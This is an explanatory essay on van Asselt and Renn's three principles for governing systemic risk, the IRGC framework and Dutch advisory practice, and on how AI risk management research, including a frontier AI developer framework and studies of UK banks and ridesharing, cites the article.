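# Van Asselt and Renn's principles for governing systemic risk, applied to AI

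## The risks the principles are for, and the framework behind them

Risk governance is a field of research and policy advice about how many public and private actors deal with risks together. It grew out of doubts about an older routine, in which experts calculate the probability and severity of a harm and officials then decide whether to act. Marjolein van Asselt and Ortwin Renn's article *Risk governance* (2011) condenses the field's proposals into three principles: communication and inclusion, integration, and reflection. Roughly, those who govern a risk should involve the people it concerns, bring together the relevant knowledge and values, and keep reconsidering what they are doing. The article grew out of arguments over floods, food, chemicals and new technologies, and out of a framework Renn wrote six years earlier. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the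 article.

### Where the article came from

Van Asselt worked at Maastricht University, and Renn was professor of environmental sociology and technology assessment at Stuttgart. The Dutch government prompted their article by asking several advisory bodies how public policy should handle risks that were still scientifically uncertain. *Uncertainty, precaution and risk governance* (Van Asselt and van Bree, 2011), the editorial of the special issue that carried the article, recounts the answers four of these bodies gave between 2003 and 2008.

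The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) argued in 2003 that no blueprint exists for new and uncertain risks, and recommended that officials develop adaptive strategies with stakeholders. The RMNO, an advisory council on environmental research, wanted experts to become "early listeners" who take other people's warnings seriously. The Health Council described precaution as a careful way of deciding under uncertainty that had to weigh an activity's benefits too and need not end in a ban. The Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), a government think tank, went further than the others. Its *Uncertain Safety* (2009), the English version of a 2008 report, concluded that the classical calculation of chance and damage suits only the special case of problems with little or no uncertainty, and should stop serving as the general standard.

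The editorial treats the agreement between bodies with such different mandates as significant, and calls it partly serendipitous. Shared sources and people probably helped. The PBL and the WRR both drew on a scheme of risk types that Renn and Andreas Klinke had published in 2002. Van Asselt had co-written one of the RMNO's reports, and the WRR's *Onzekere veiligheid*, the Dutch original of *Uncertain Safety*, lists van Asselt as a council member.

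The PBL, the RMNO and the WRR then organised a conference in Scheveningen on 13 May 2009 on the limits of the risk approach. Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management in London, gave the keynote, and an interviewer questioned Renn on stage. Afterwards the organisers had the contributions turned into papers for the *Journal of Risk Research*. Its April 2011 issue contains van Asselt and Renn's article and some criticism of the ideas behind it.

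### From a description to an ideal

Political scientists use "governance" as a descriptive word, without implying that the decisions it describes are good. Within a country, it refers to how government, firms and civil society interact to make collective decisions. Between countries, it refers to binding arrangements that states and other actors reach with no authority above them.

Van Asselt and Renn applied the word "governance" to risk and attached a standard to it. They asked whether risk governance was only a new fashion, and answered that it should provide a conceptual and normative basis for dealing responsibly with difficult risks. Critics can hold regulators to such an ideal, but unlike a description, it needs a defence of the values behind it. Someone who thinks experts and elected officials should settle such matters alone disagrees with van Asselt and Renn about values, and evidence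 that many other actors already take part will not resolve that disagreement.

### Simple and systemic risks

A simple risk is one that analysts can calculate adequately from the probability and size of a harm. Car accidents are the usual example because they are frequent, their causes are fairly plain, and few people dispute what is bad about them. Renn (2008) points out in *White Paper on Risk Governance* that a simple risk can still be large. Most of the definitions below come from that text, which reprints the framework published in 2005 by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent advisory organisation.

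Van Asselt and Renn call a risk systemic if it is uncertain, complex or ambiguous, or a combination of these. The term has other meanings. Renn's white paper took it from the OECD, which used it for risks to health or the environment that are embedded in a wider web of social, financial and economic consequences. IRGC's revised introduction to the framework (2017) uses it for the possible breakdown of an entire system, and the EU's AI Act defines it differently again.

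Complexity means that the links between a harm and its many possible causes are hard to identify and measure. Toxic substances, for instance, may strengthen or weaken one another's effects, cause harm only after years, and affect some people more than others. The knowledge needed may well exist or be obtainable, but specialists have to assemble it, and they may disagree as they do.

Uncertainty is a lack of reliable knowledge about whether, how or how badly a harm will occur. Renn's examples include the long-term effects of releasing genetically modified species into the natural environment. He divides uncertainty into five components: differences in vulnerability among those exposed, modelling errors, genuine chance, the limited boundaries of any model, and ignorance. He says more research can reduce only the first two. It is odd to exclude ignorance, since research sometimes ends it, but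 the practical advice is still sound. Where much uncertainty remains, risk managers need ranges, loss scenarios and a stated level of confidence alongside any single estimate.

In this literature, ambiguity means that there are several legitimate viewpoints from which to judge whether a risk is acceptable. In Renn's clearest example, the statistics on bicycle helmets are straightforward, yet some countries let cyclists choose whether to wear one and others are more paternalistic. This is normative ambiguity, or disagreement about what is tolerable. More data may reduce uncertainty, but it would not help resolve the disagreement about helmets. Interpretative ambiguity is disagreement about what an agreed finding means. If electromagnetic radiation intensifies brain activity, scientists can accept the measurement and still disagree about whether it shows harm or a harmless bodily response.

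Renn adds that complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity describe the state of knowledge about a hazard rather than the hazard itself.

Van Asselt and Renn, as summarised by van Asselt and van Bree, say a broad literature consistently finds that regulators and managers treat systemic risks "as if they were simple". This is a reading of the literature rather than a count of regulatory decisions, so it cannot show how common the error is, but individual cases illustrate it. Renn and Walker, in *Global Risk Governance*, the 2008 volume that contains the white paper, describe a barrage on the Nagara River that Japanese planners conceived in the 1960s to secure water supplies and reduce flooding. Groups worried about ecology and fisheries went to court, and more than 25 years passed before the barrage was complete. The planners had dealt with one set of risks and overlooked others that mattered to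 other people. The mismatch over genetically modified food was different. Surveys that Renn cites found people asking whether rich countries needed such food at all and whether tampering with nature was right, questions that a better toxicological study cannot answer.

### The IRGC framework, phase by phase

The framework sets out how to handle a risk, from framing it to managing it. Renn and Walker divide this process into five phases, with communication at the centre of the other four.

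Pre-assessment starts from early signs of harm and rival views of the problem. Consumers may see artificial additives as the risk in food, while manufacturers worry more about pathogens that multiply when customers store food badly. Participants try to agree on how to frame the problem and check that someone is watching for warning signs. They also choose how to assess the risk and set scientific conventions that outsiders can inspect, such as what counts as an adverse effect and how to extrapolate from animals to humans.

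Appraisal produces two bodies of knowledge, a risk assessment and a concern assessment. In the risk assessment, natural scientists and engineers identify the hazard, study who or what is exposed and how vulnerable they are, and estimate the risk, where possible as a probability distribution over consequences. In the concern assessment, social scientists use surveys, focus groups and economic models to find out what people associate with the risk and what secondary effects might follow, such as protest, liability claims or lost trust. Renn wanted scientists to dominate the whole phase, with stakeholders taking part directly only if their knowledge would improve the assessment. A concern assessment therefore studies people's worries without giving them a vote.

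The IRGC uses North Sea herring to illustrate how the two assessments work together. Stocks collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored early warnings, and the fishery closed. When warning signs returned in 1995, officials quickly imposed quotas and involved the affected fishermen, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without a temporary closure. The IRGC credits the combination of stock science and attention to the industry's concerns. That is plausible, but regulators also understood the fish better than they had twenty years earlier, and one case is not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

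Characterisation and evaluation turn the results of appraisal into a judgement. Characterisation uses evidence to profile the risk, describe the remaining uncertainties, assess how serious the risk is and suggest some options for reducing it. Evaluation brings in values, including the need for the activity, its benefits and the possible substitutes. A risk is acceptable if it needs no further reduction, tolerable if the benefits justify it provided it is reduced, and intolerable if people should avoid it. Renn calls drawing these lines one of the hardest tasks in risk governance. He mentions round tables in the Swiss canton of Basel where industry, officials, environmentalists and neighbourhood groups tried to draw them by consensus.

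Management begins with all of this material. Managers generate options, from technical standards and taxes to insurance and labelling, and compare them on effectiveness, cost, side effects, fairness and public acceptance. They then select measures, put them into force and monitor them. The phase also produces new information, which may reopen an earlier phase. Renn describes the order of the phases as more logical than chronological, with many loops.

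Communication accompanies every phase. It includes exchange between the people who produce knowledge and the people who make decisions, and two-way dialogue with everyone else. The IRGC otherwise wants the responsibilities of knowledge producers and decision-makers kept separate. The 2017 revision groups stakeholder engagement and social context with communication as "cross-cutting aspects", and lists typical failures for each phase. For evaluation, these include both excluding stakeholders and the inertia that can result from including too many.

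The distinction between classes of risk matters mainly for management. Renn assigned each class a strategy and a form of deliberation, and a wider range of people takes part as knowledge becomes less certain or more contested.

| Class of risk | Management strategy | Typical instruments | Who deliberates, and about what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Routine | Risk-benefit analysis, technical standards, labelling | Mainly the responsible agency, about efficient means |
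| Complex | Expert characterisation of the risk; robustness | Methods for finding expert consensus, safety factors, redundant devices | Experts from several disciplines, about the facts |
| Uncertain | Precaution; resilience | Containment, close monitoring, several means to the same end | Experts and stakeholders, about how much uncertain risk to tolerate |
| Ambiguous | Discourse | Conflict resolution | Experts, stakeholders and the wider public, about values and framing |

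Robustness means preparing people or structures for a known threat, for example by giving people iodine tablets to protect against radiation. Resilience, a related idea, means protecting against surprises, for example by having several ways to obtain the same benefit. When uncertainty is high, Renn mainly wants to avoid irreversible steps, so he recommends introducing a risky activity gradually, in a form that managers can stop or reverse as they learn more.

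### When a risk changes class

Some early readers found the framework too elaborate. The IRGC had presented it as work in progress and commissioned reviews, including one by Löfstedt and van Asselt. Their chapter in Renn and Walker's volume acknowledged the framework's strengths but argued for further simplification, "adequate positioning" and some rethinking. Van Asselt had therefore published criticism of the framework before writing with its author, Renn.

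De Vries, Verhoeven and Boeckhout (2011) raised a sharper objection in the special issue itself. Their paper, *Taming uncertainty*, presented the WRR's approach and criticised the matching of strategies to classes of risk. Matching helps only if a risk stays in its class long enough for the strategy to fit, but risk problems move between classes, so the classification is an unreliable guide for policy-makers. People may also disagree about a risk's class at any one moment, since one group may contest what looks simple to another.

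*Uncertain Safety* describes three cases in which the type of risk problem changed. Experts and officials at first handled nuclear energy as a mixture of simple and complex problems, but the risks became uncertain and ambiguous once long-term waste storage and the spread of nuclear weapons entered the discussion. Asbestos changed from an uncertain problem to a complex one and finally to a simple one that allows clear-cut policy. Dutch flood managers were trained on problems they could calculate, but climate change made their work uncertain, and having to designate emergency overflow areas made it ambiguous as well.

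De Vries and colleagues see the migration as a sign of a deeper mistake about what risk is. Turning an uncertainty into a calculable risk takes considerable effort and may fail. Risk is therefore one possible result of an inquiry that begins in uncertainty, and policy should start by organising that inquiry rather than by classifying the problem.

The WRR drew a milder conclusion from the same cases. Its report lists the migrations and says that any classification comes with "a time index", but still calls the classes a useful tool. Renn could also reply that if the classes describe knowledge, they should change when knowledge does. His white paper tells managers to switch to the tools for uncertainty when research on a complex risk leaves wide margins of doubt, and the 2017 revision concedes that the characteristics of risks can shift over time.

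This reply works well for changes that research reveals, but less well for changes that depend on who is present. In Renn's scheme, a risk's class determines who deliberates about it, and if the risk is classed as simple, hardly anyone outside the responsible agency takes part. Yet the WRR observes that a problem can change class because a new party joins the discussion. A mistaken first classification may therefore keep out the people who would have corrected it. Concern assessment offers some protection because researchers may pick up the objection in a survey, but only if the agency commissions one for a risk it already regards as routine.

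Van Asselt and Renn's principles avoid part of this difficulty because they are not tied to a stage or a class. Van Asselt and van Bree insist that people should consider the principles consistently throughout any attempt to govern a risk that involves uncertainty, complexity or ambiguity, rather than treat them as separate steps or activities. On this view, nobody has to reclassify nuclear power before inviting people who worry about its waste. Those people should have been involved from the start, and the officials in charge should have regularly asked whether their understanding of the problem still held. The editorial calls the special issue's move away from taxonomies a step "backwards", to the question of which principles any framework should rest on.

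The principles are meant for systemic risks, so somebody must still judge whether a risk is simple enough for routine handling, and that judgement can go wrong in the way de Vries and colleagues describe. The principles also give officials less specific guidance. Renn's table lists safety factors and redundant devices as measures for managers facing a complex risk, and no principle of integration is as definite. Readers of the article also still use the classes. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* cites van Asselt and Renn for the routine, expert-informed and discursive strategies, which are three of the four in Renn's scheme.

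## What each of the three principles asks

Van Asselt and Renn offer their principles as "a synthesis of what needs to be seriously considered" by anyone organising a process to govern risks, such as a ministry, a regulator, an advisory council or a group of firms. The principles leave the choice of procedure to the organisers, so much of the practical detail comes from companion work, especially Renn's writing on participation.

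As a running example, suppose an operator wants to put up a phone mast beside a school. Engineers can measure the electromagnetic field, but some scientists and parents doubt that years of weak exposure are harmless, and nearly everyone in the dispute owns a phone.

### Communication and inclusion

The first principle combines communication and inclusion. Communication means that those who study a risk, those who decide about it and those who bear it exchange what they know and think. Inclusion means that those concerned also take part in the decision. An operator that posts leaflets about field strengths informs the parents, and an agency that holds an evening meeting and writes down their complaints also listens to them. But neither includes them unless what they say can affect where the mast goes or whether it is built. Renn and Schweizer (2008) warn in *Inclusive Risk Governance* that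 a willingness to listen to public concerns is not enough without a structure that brings those concerns into the decision.

The case for inclusion is that any risk decision needs knowledge of the likely consequences and criteria for judging them, and governments, businesses, scientists and civil society organisations each have some of both. Renn and Schweizer therefore want organisers to bring in representatives of all the relevant groups, enable them to contribute, frame the problem with them and work towards a shared understanding of the options. Everyone should have a fair chance to state a view, and the forum needs to be connected to the body that will carry out the decision so that the discussion can affect what is done.

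According to van Asselt and van Bree, the PBL advised in 2003 involving stakeholders early, in framing the problem, setting up the assessment models and spelling out the uncertainties. The Dutch environment ministry followed in 2004 with guidance calling for citizens to take part earlier. This goes further than Renn's white paper, which lets scientists dominate the appraisal.

In his slides, Renn (2013) breaks the task into design questions. For inclusion, organisers decide who takes part and what they discuss, which may be finished policy options or the framing of the problem. They also decide which levels of government to involve, and how large an area and how long a period to consider. Renn lists future generations here, so someone has to speak for them. Closure means narrowing the options and reaching a result. For that, participants need to know what evidence is acceptable, how they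 will weigh competing arguments, and whether they will decide by consensus, compromise or vote.

Renn and Schweizer argue that answering these questions requires some idea of what participation is for. They distinguish six such ideas, which real processes usually mix.

| Concept | Who should take part | Typical methods | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | People with relevant scientific, practical or local knowledge | Hearings, advisory committees, repeated expert surveys | A better-informed decision |
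| Neo-liberal | The affected population, with preferences represented in proportion | Referendums, focus groups, mediation | A solution that benefits everyone, or whose winners could compensate the losers |
| Deliberative | People who can supply all the relevant arguments, however few hold them | Citizen forums, consensus-oriented meetings | Agreement through argument |
| Anthropological | Laypeople with no stake who reflect the make-up of the population | Citizen juries, consensus conferences | A common-sense verdict |
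| Emancipatory | Less privileged groups | Town meetings, tribunals | Participants better able to fight for their interests |
| Post-modern | Dissenters and minorities in particular | Open forums, panel discussions | A visible range of views, with no need for agreement |

The choice of concept affects the people around the mast. A neo-liberal organiser would find out how many residents object and might offer them compensation. A deliberative organiser would want a good argument considered even if only one resident held it. A citizen jury would hear the parents as witnesses but keep them off the panel because they have a stake. Organisers would also disagree about what counts as failure. Meetings that left the dispute unresolved but a poor neighbourhood better organised would disappoint a functionalist and please an emancipatory organiser. Renn and Schweizer think this disagreement is one reason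 participation is so hard to evaluate.

For problems of biodiversity and land use, Renn and Schweizer favour a mixture of the functionalist and deliberative concepts. Researchers use systematic, replicable methods to test factual claims, including those made by residents, and participants then weigh the arguments as equals. Participants rarely agree fully. More often, they tolerate an option that leaves them worse off because they accept that it serves the common good, an outcome that Renn and Schweizer report from their own work on siting disputes. In a compromise, by contrast, each side bargains for a second or third choice that it can accept. At a minimum, participants can come to understand why they disagree. They can then hand several worked-out options to an agency, a parliament or the voters, so inclusion does not require elected bodies to give up the final decision.

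Signs that inclusion is failing include a group rejecting the framing and walking out, a well-organised interest dominating, and someone who gains from deadlock working to produce it. Renn and Schweizer cite evidence that participants come to trust one another under the right conditions, particularly in local disputes where people know each other and the issue is close at hand. They expect much more difficulty with a subject like biodiversity. Success in a local dispute over where to put a mast may therefore be weak evidence that a national or international process would work.

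Löfstedt and colleagues raised the most serious objection in the special issue that carried van Asselt and Renn's article. They questioned whether regulators were ready for transparency, whether public deliberation increases trust, and how to correct for participants selecting themselves. They also described three cases in which campaigning academics, pressure groups or the media had greatly amplified an uncertain risk. According to van Asselt and van Bree, the consequences included reduced patient safety, unnecessary market restrictions and products being replaced by riskier ones. On this evidence, opening up a process can increase the total risk. Löfstedt and colleagues did not reject the new approach, but they wanted better-targeted deliberation, regulators who communicate more competently, and scientific peer review of the risk assessments behind policy.

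The editors replied that organisers should apply the principles reflexively, staying alert to early problems and unforeseen consequences. This is reasonable but incomplete. A regulator who learns that a campaign exaggerated a danger may do better next time, but patients may already have stopped taking a useful medicine. The more specific remedies look stronger. Peer review helps settle what evidence is acceptable before a dispute becomes heated, and a jury drawn by quota reduces the advantage of those who turn up uninvited. But peer review can keep out local knowledge, and a jury keeps out the people most affected.

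### Integration

Integration concerns how decision-makers use different kinds of knowledge and values after collecting them. An agency that invited every parent at the school but based its decision only on the engineers' measurements would have held an open process without integrating anything. A committee of scientists could integrate to some degree behind closed doors by taking surveys of public concern seriously.

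*Integrated Environmental Health Impact Assessment for Risk Governance Purposes* describes how environmental risk management moved beyond the direct hazards of single pollutants, with appraisals coming to include people's perceptions and concerns, fairness, benefits, sustainability, uncertainty and precaution. Benefits belong on the list because, as the IRGC (2017) notes, they usually interconnect with the risks, as when a mast that worries parents also carries emergency calls.

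The RMNO took a wider view of what should count as knowledge. For new risks, it suggested starting from gaps in knowledge and even from speculation, drawing the boundaries of the system broadly, and using analogies and anecdotal evidence. A parent's report of headaches may be a good reason to investigate a mast, especially when the technology is too new for anyone to have better data. The report does not show that the mast caused the headaches, though, and many scientists will object to using anecdotes.

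These materials need to be combined in every phase of the IRGC framework, from choosing which harms to assess, to judging whether the risk is tolerable, to comparing possible measures. The WRR likewise says that policy-makers should weigh normative issues as well as technical ones and not follow expertise blindly.

A process that does this well should produce a reasoned judgement that shows an outsider how each input mattered. No formula converts a measured field strength and a parent's sense of unfairness into one score, so the organisers have to explain in words how they weighed them. Failure is often visible in the final document. The conclusions may ignore a survey of concerns included in an appendix, or officials may answer a complaint about having no say with more measurements. The process also fails when strong feeling displaces good evidence and a regulator restricts something whose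 replacement is worse.

Renn and Schweizer believe that the best way to integrate knowledge and values is to involve the people who hold them. They call this a normative belief, and it is open to challenge because Löfstedt and colleagues' cases suggest that some participants bring in selected evidence and make the overall picture worse. Integration therefore needs its own standard, and having many participants is weak evidence that a process meets it.

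### Reflection

Under the reflection principle, the people involved repeatedly reconsider together how they are handling the risk. They ask whether they framed the problem well, whether their assumptions still hold, whether the right people are present and whether the measures are working. The principle is meant to counter routine, in which an official compares the mast's emissions with a legal limit, finds them below it and closes the file. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* draws on van Asselt and Renn to make a similar point, that risk management by discourse is dynamic and iterative rather than linear.

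Reconsideration is useful from the first framing onwards, including after the decision. The Dutch Health Council, for example, wanted officials to monitor the outcome of precautionary measures and adjust policy as new information arrived. Experts have a particular duty to reconsider because they know the weak points of their own assessments. The RMNO thought many experts had a latent awareness of uncertainty that society should encourage, and it called for more training on uncertainty. But experts should not reflect alone, because people outside a discipline are often better placed to notice an assumption that everyone inside it shares.

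The old question in risk research, "How safe is safe enough?", suits such a discussion. A measurement can show how far the mast's field is below a limit, but somebody chose that limit. The answer may reasonably change when scientists learn more about the harm, a safer alternative becomes available, or the benefit changes. Parents who would accept a mast that brings the first reliable signal to a village might object to a third one that only speeds up video.

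Failure is harder to detect here than with the other principles, because a committee can review its policy every year and have good reasons to change nothing. It helps if the participants have written down their main assumptions and the findings that would make them reopen the decision. Without such a record, a review easily becomes routine. Having the relevant knowledge on file is not enough either. In 2013, the Robert Koch Institute and other German agencies prepared a scenario for parliament of a pandemic caused by a SARS-type virus. They expected such an event once every 100 to 1,000 years, with enormous damage to health and the economy. Covid-19 still severely tested Germany's arrangements several years later.

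### Why the principles are not steps

A single early decision can involve all three principles, so the agency can't simply invite people first, combine their knowledge next and reflect at the end. When it defines the harms it will study around the mast, for example, it could count only heating of body tissue or also include poor sleep and anxiety. The choice depends on whom the agency asks and what evidence it admits, and the agency may need to revisit it when a new study appears. If the agency reflected only at the end, its original definition would already have determined most of the results. Families who moved to the area later would be unable to take part if inclusion ended after the opening meeting.

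Applying the principles together creates difficulties. Renn and Schweizer acknowledge that each additional viewpoint makes agreement harder to reach. Integration adds disputes about which kinds of evidence to trust, and reflection can reopen a question that participants had worked hard to settle. Delay also harms people exposed to a real hazard and people who go without a useful product. Van Asselt and Renn want organisers to consider all the principles seriously, but that does not determine how much delay to accept for another round of consultation.

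The RMNO doubted that accepting uncertainty must lead to paralysis. It called decisions about new risks "tragic choices" because any option, including waiting, can have unforeseen or unwanted consequences. That is a reason to decide without pretending to be certain. Renn and Schweizer also do not regard closure as the final word on a matter. An agency could approve the mast for five years, publish its reasons and say what evidence would prompt an earlier review. This works well for a mast, which the operator can take down, but much less well for an organism that nobody can recall after its release.

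### Precaution as a further principle

Several contributors to the special issue wanted to rethink the precautionary principle, and the editors proposed that, once rethought, it could serve as another basic principle of risk governance. In EU law, the principle permits authorities to act despite scientific uncertainty. Van Asselt and van Bree would read it more broadly, as "the obligation to take uncertainty seriously", at every stage from framing to regulation. The WRR had already moved in this direction, arguing that responsibility should extend beyond foreseeable harms and that policy should start from the vulnerability of people and the environment.

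Part of the motive was dissatisfaction with courts. Rogers, who reviewed the EU cases for the special issue, pointed out that a court has to rule, and so has to produce certainty even where the science is uncertain. Judges could have issued provisional orders but did not. Rogers thought many of the cases would have been unnecessary if the parties had met and pooled their knowledge.

The editors concluded that precaution has little to offer as a legal principle. This seems too strong, given the evidence in their own issue. Jaap Spier, an advocate-general at the Dutch Supreme Court, found cases in which courts had held states to a duty to act proactively, and a legal claim may be the only recourse for people who were not invited to the discussion. The broader reading of precaution overlaps with reflection, which already requires people to examine what they do not know, but it adds a clearer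 obligation not to treat missing evidence of harm as evidence of safety. It does not specify how much protection is warranted when the evidence is thin.

### Two tests in Dutch practice

Van Dijk and colleagues looked at what this kind of precaution would require of scientific advisers. They compared how the Dutch Health Council and its Belgian counterpart, the Superior Health Council, had handled possible health effects of electromagnetic fields, and how the two councils could do so. They treated the issue as uncertain because at least some relevant scientists and stakeholders did. This low threshold prevents a majority from dismissing early warnings, but it also lets a determined minority keep almost any question open, which is close to what worried Löfstedt and colleagues.

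They advised the councils that experts should accept questions from non-experts, admit disagreement within science and concentrate on the uncertainties that trigger public concern. Experts should explain what would follow from different readings of the limited evidence and describe several courses of action, leaving politicians to choose between being "venturous or cautious". Experts could also expose dubious products that companies sell as protection against radiation. These steps show what integration and reflection could look like in an advisory report. However, the comparison concerns how advisers should behave, not whether ministers make better decisions with such advice.

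*The Use of Risk Governance Principles in Practice* (2019) examined how the RIVM, the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, dealt with actual risk issues, focusing on the IRGC framework. Little research had examined how large risk institutes try to put the principles into effect. The study cites work on electromagnetic fields and on nanosilica, a very fine form of silica found in food. The RIVM was well placed to try the principles because it had helped the government develop a national risk governance strategy and had its own research budget, which staff could use to experiment.

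Even there, according to the study, policy-makers who acknowledge that some risks are complex, uncertain or ambiguous still expect the institute to give clear answers. Van Asselt and Ellen Vos wrote about this "uncertainty paradox" in 2006. It makes van Dijk and colleagues' advice harder to follow than it sounds, because a minister who wanted a yes or no may see a careful account of rival interpretations as a failure to do the job.

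*The Use of Risk Governance Principles in Practice* cites some work that resembles what the principles require. In 2005, the year the IRGC framework appeared, the RIVM published an exploratory study of people's concerns about mobile phone base stations. Researchers also studied the presence and risks of nanosilica in food in 2011, gaps in its risk assessment in 2013, and new insights into the additive E551 in 2015. Good scientists might have done all of this without a framework. A willing institute with money for experiments is also an easier setting than most, so obstacles found there probably exist elsewhere, but its successes may be harder to repeat.

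### A later framework for systemic risks

Risk researchers have since proposed a framework with five principles: reflection, iteration, inclusion, transparency and accountability. It uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, to mean a breakdown in a system society depends on, such as health care or energy. The framework keeps the IRGC's phases, with participation throughout, and makes explicit that reflection requires people to go back and repeat earlier work. Transparency and accountability are the more substantial additions. Van Asselt and Renn's first principle gives people a part in a decision, but when harm spreads across borders and sectors, those people also need to know who was responsible for preventing it.

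Integration is no longer a separate principle, but much of its content is part of a new analysis of systems at three levels. Analysts study the system the risk arises from, the institutions and rules around it, and the public controversies about it. For a pandemic, they would combine knowledge of the virus and supply chains with a map of the responsible agencies and a study of people's objections to restrictions.

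In the framework's account of Covid-19, governments understandably put the medical risk first early in the emergency. In the lull between the first and second waves, they had time to study public concerns systematically and hold citizens' assemblies on the conflicts between health, freedom and fairness. This could have revealed the discontent that later hampered some measures. The argument is plausible but made in hindsight, and the framework still needs empirical trials to show whether assemblies held in those months would have changed what governments did.

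## How research on AI risk cites and uses the article

Researchers who write about AI cite van Asselt and Renn mostly for a definition of risk governance, or for their types of risk and ways of handling them. None of the AI studies discussed below organises its analysis around all three principles. Some of the ideas behind the principles have still reached the field, usually through other authors.

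### A definition for use inside banks

For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed nine practitioners from different organisations in the UK financial sector about how they manage the risks of AI. Finance was a sensible sector to study because many firms already had staff who checked their mathematical models for errors. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority also found in 2022 that 72% of UK financial organisations were designing or introducing AI systems.

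McGee, citing page 443 of the article, defines risk governance as critical research into the "complex, interacting networks in which choices and decisions are made around risks". McGee then connects this to enterprise risk management, in which a company handles all its risks together instead of department by department, often with a dedicated team that issues directives and carries out audits. Because McGee has already defined risk as the effect of an uncertain event on business goals, the networks in the definition now include only the parts of one company.

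Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans. In van Asselt and Renn's sense, the network around that risk includes applicants, consumer groups, regulators, the supplier of the model and other banks that use it. In enterprise risk management, applicants matter mainly as a source of complaints, lawsuits and bad publicity. If the bank wrongly rejects creditworthy people in one district and they never find out why, it may record hardly any risk. Auditors could confirm that staff followed the bank's rules, but they would not examine whether applicants had reason to accept those rules.

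McGee expects better risk management inside the firm to protect consumers and society. The literature review also mentions Budish (2021), who wanted a more qualitative and responsive approach to AI risk that includes stakeholders. A version of inclusion therefore appears in the study, but McGee took it from Budish rather than from Van Asselt and Renn's article, which made inclusion a principle.

The interviewees' organisations had converged on three practices: human oversight of AI systems, extensive testing, and a decentralised structure. In that structure, the people closest to a model identify, monitor and reduce its risks, while a central risk team guides its use with the whole company in mind. McGee offers these practices as tentative best practice but attributes part of the convergence to pressure from financial regulators. Firms may share a practice because a regulator demands it,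 whether or not it works. None of the organisations was using high-risk AI, so the interviews don't cover the cases where the absence of affected people would matter most.

McGee also draws on a 2023 workshop study of AI accountability by Hohma and colleagues. The study suggests that organisations should involve both risk managers and the people closest to the models when responding to AI risks as they materialise, which is also a form of inclusion, though among colleagues.

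AI safety experts used the article in a similar way in 2026. They defined risk governance as the process that connects evaluations, decisions and actions on risk to the strategy and objectives of an organisation or other entity. For this definition they cited van Asselt and Renn alongside Lundqvist (2015), an accounting paper on why firms adopt risk governance. The definition suits Lundqvist much better, because a dispute between residents, industry and officials has no single strategy or set of objectives to connect a decision to. The experts added that risk governance may include laws, regulation and international standards, which preserves part of the wider meaning.

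### "Who does what" at an AI developer

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want the developers of the most advanced AI models to adopt methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The framework's four components are identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and risk governance, which means settling "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done". They credit Lundqvist alone for their definition of risk governance.

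In practice, a named senior manager owns each risk. A chief risk officer advises and challenges these managers but makes no risk decisions, because someone who did both would have a conflict of interest. The board oversees senior management, internal auditors report to the board's audit committee, and outside specialists run further checks. Employees can report problems anonymously. The company also publishes information about its risks, its governance structure and any incidents.

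This is useful detail that van Asselt and Renn's principles lack. A company could consult widely, weigh everything it heard and reconsider its decisions every month without anyone having clear authority to stop a dangerous release. But this part of the framework treats people outside the company mostly as readers of its disclosures, so it provides for communication but not inclusion.

The public has a larger role in another component, risk analysis. Campos and colleagues ask developers to work from a risk tolerance, a level of risk the developers commit not to exceed. They think regulators should set this level through democratically legitimate processes, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic aircraft failures to less than one per billion flight hours. They also think developers should state their own limits and consult the public about them until regulators set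 limits for AI.

Developers would then translate the tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for signs of danger and one for safeguards. In a fictional example, once a model scores 60% on a test of hacking skills, its developer must reach a specified level of security, which keeps the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer cannot reach that level, it has to pause development.

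The public's place in the framework matters because a company could adopt the whole governance component, including risk owners, auditors and board committees, and diligently apply it to a risk tolerance it had chosen alone. As of early 2026, there was no established way to validate a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before it released a model.

The framework comes closer to the reflection principle in its use of open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers outside the categories the developer has already listed. Their findings can lead the developer to reconsider its original assumptions. For example, a developer that had considered only what a model learned about biology during training would have to think again once users could give the model long documents to learn from while it worked. This is narrower than the reflection van Asselt and Renn have in mind, because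 testers mainly question how harm could occur and have less reason to ask whether the right people chose the harms to test for.

### From ridesharing to driverless cars

Public-policy researchers have taken more from the article's account of how to handle different risks, though they first cited the article only in passing. Li, Taeihagh and de Jong (2018), in *The Governance of Risks in Ridesharing*, list the article with two other works as literature on risk management and governance. They then describe five strategies for governments, which they attribute to other sources, including Renn's 2008 book.

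They applied the strategies to Singapore between January 2013 and January 2018, using seven interviews, news reports and official records. The government at first let the ride-hailing companies Uber and Grab operate freely. Taxi drivers then objected that these competitors did not have to follow the rules for taxis. In November 2014 the transport authority announced that booking services would have to register, use only licensed drivers and show their charges in advance. It also promised to consult taxi drivers, companies and commuters. A ban would have conflicted with the government's Smart Nation programme to promote new technology.

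In 2020 the same three researchers and Andreas Klinke published *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*. They cite van Asselt and Renn for the strategies mentioned earlier, for the definition of complex risks, and for the observation that most risks mix complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity. They combine this with work on planning, project management and complex systems to derive six types of government response.

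| Response | What a government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No response | Puts off decisions and makes no back-up plans | Delay on climate change because its course is uncertain |
| Prevention | Tries to avoid the risk altogether | Germany's ban on ridesharing services such as Uber |
| Precaution | Acts before anyone can determine the likelihood of a serious harm, and reviews the measures as data arrive | Policies under the EU's precautionary principle |
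| Control | Uses expert analysis and rules to limit a well-understood risk | Applying existing regulations to a new service |
| Toleration | Prepares alternatives so that a system keeps working | Keeping several sources of energy available |
| Adaptation | Learns, negotiates and changes course with others | Dutch water managers updating plans as new climate scenarios appear |

The four researchers partly match the routine strategy with prevention. This is odd because a routine safety standard usually allows an activity to continue. They match the expert-informed strategy with control. The discursive strategy has no direct counterpart, although deliberation and joint decision-making are among the options for adaptation.

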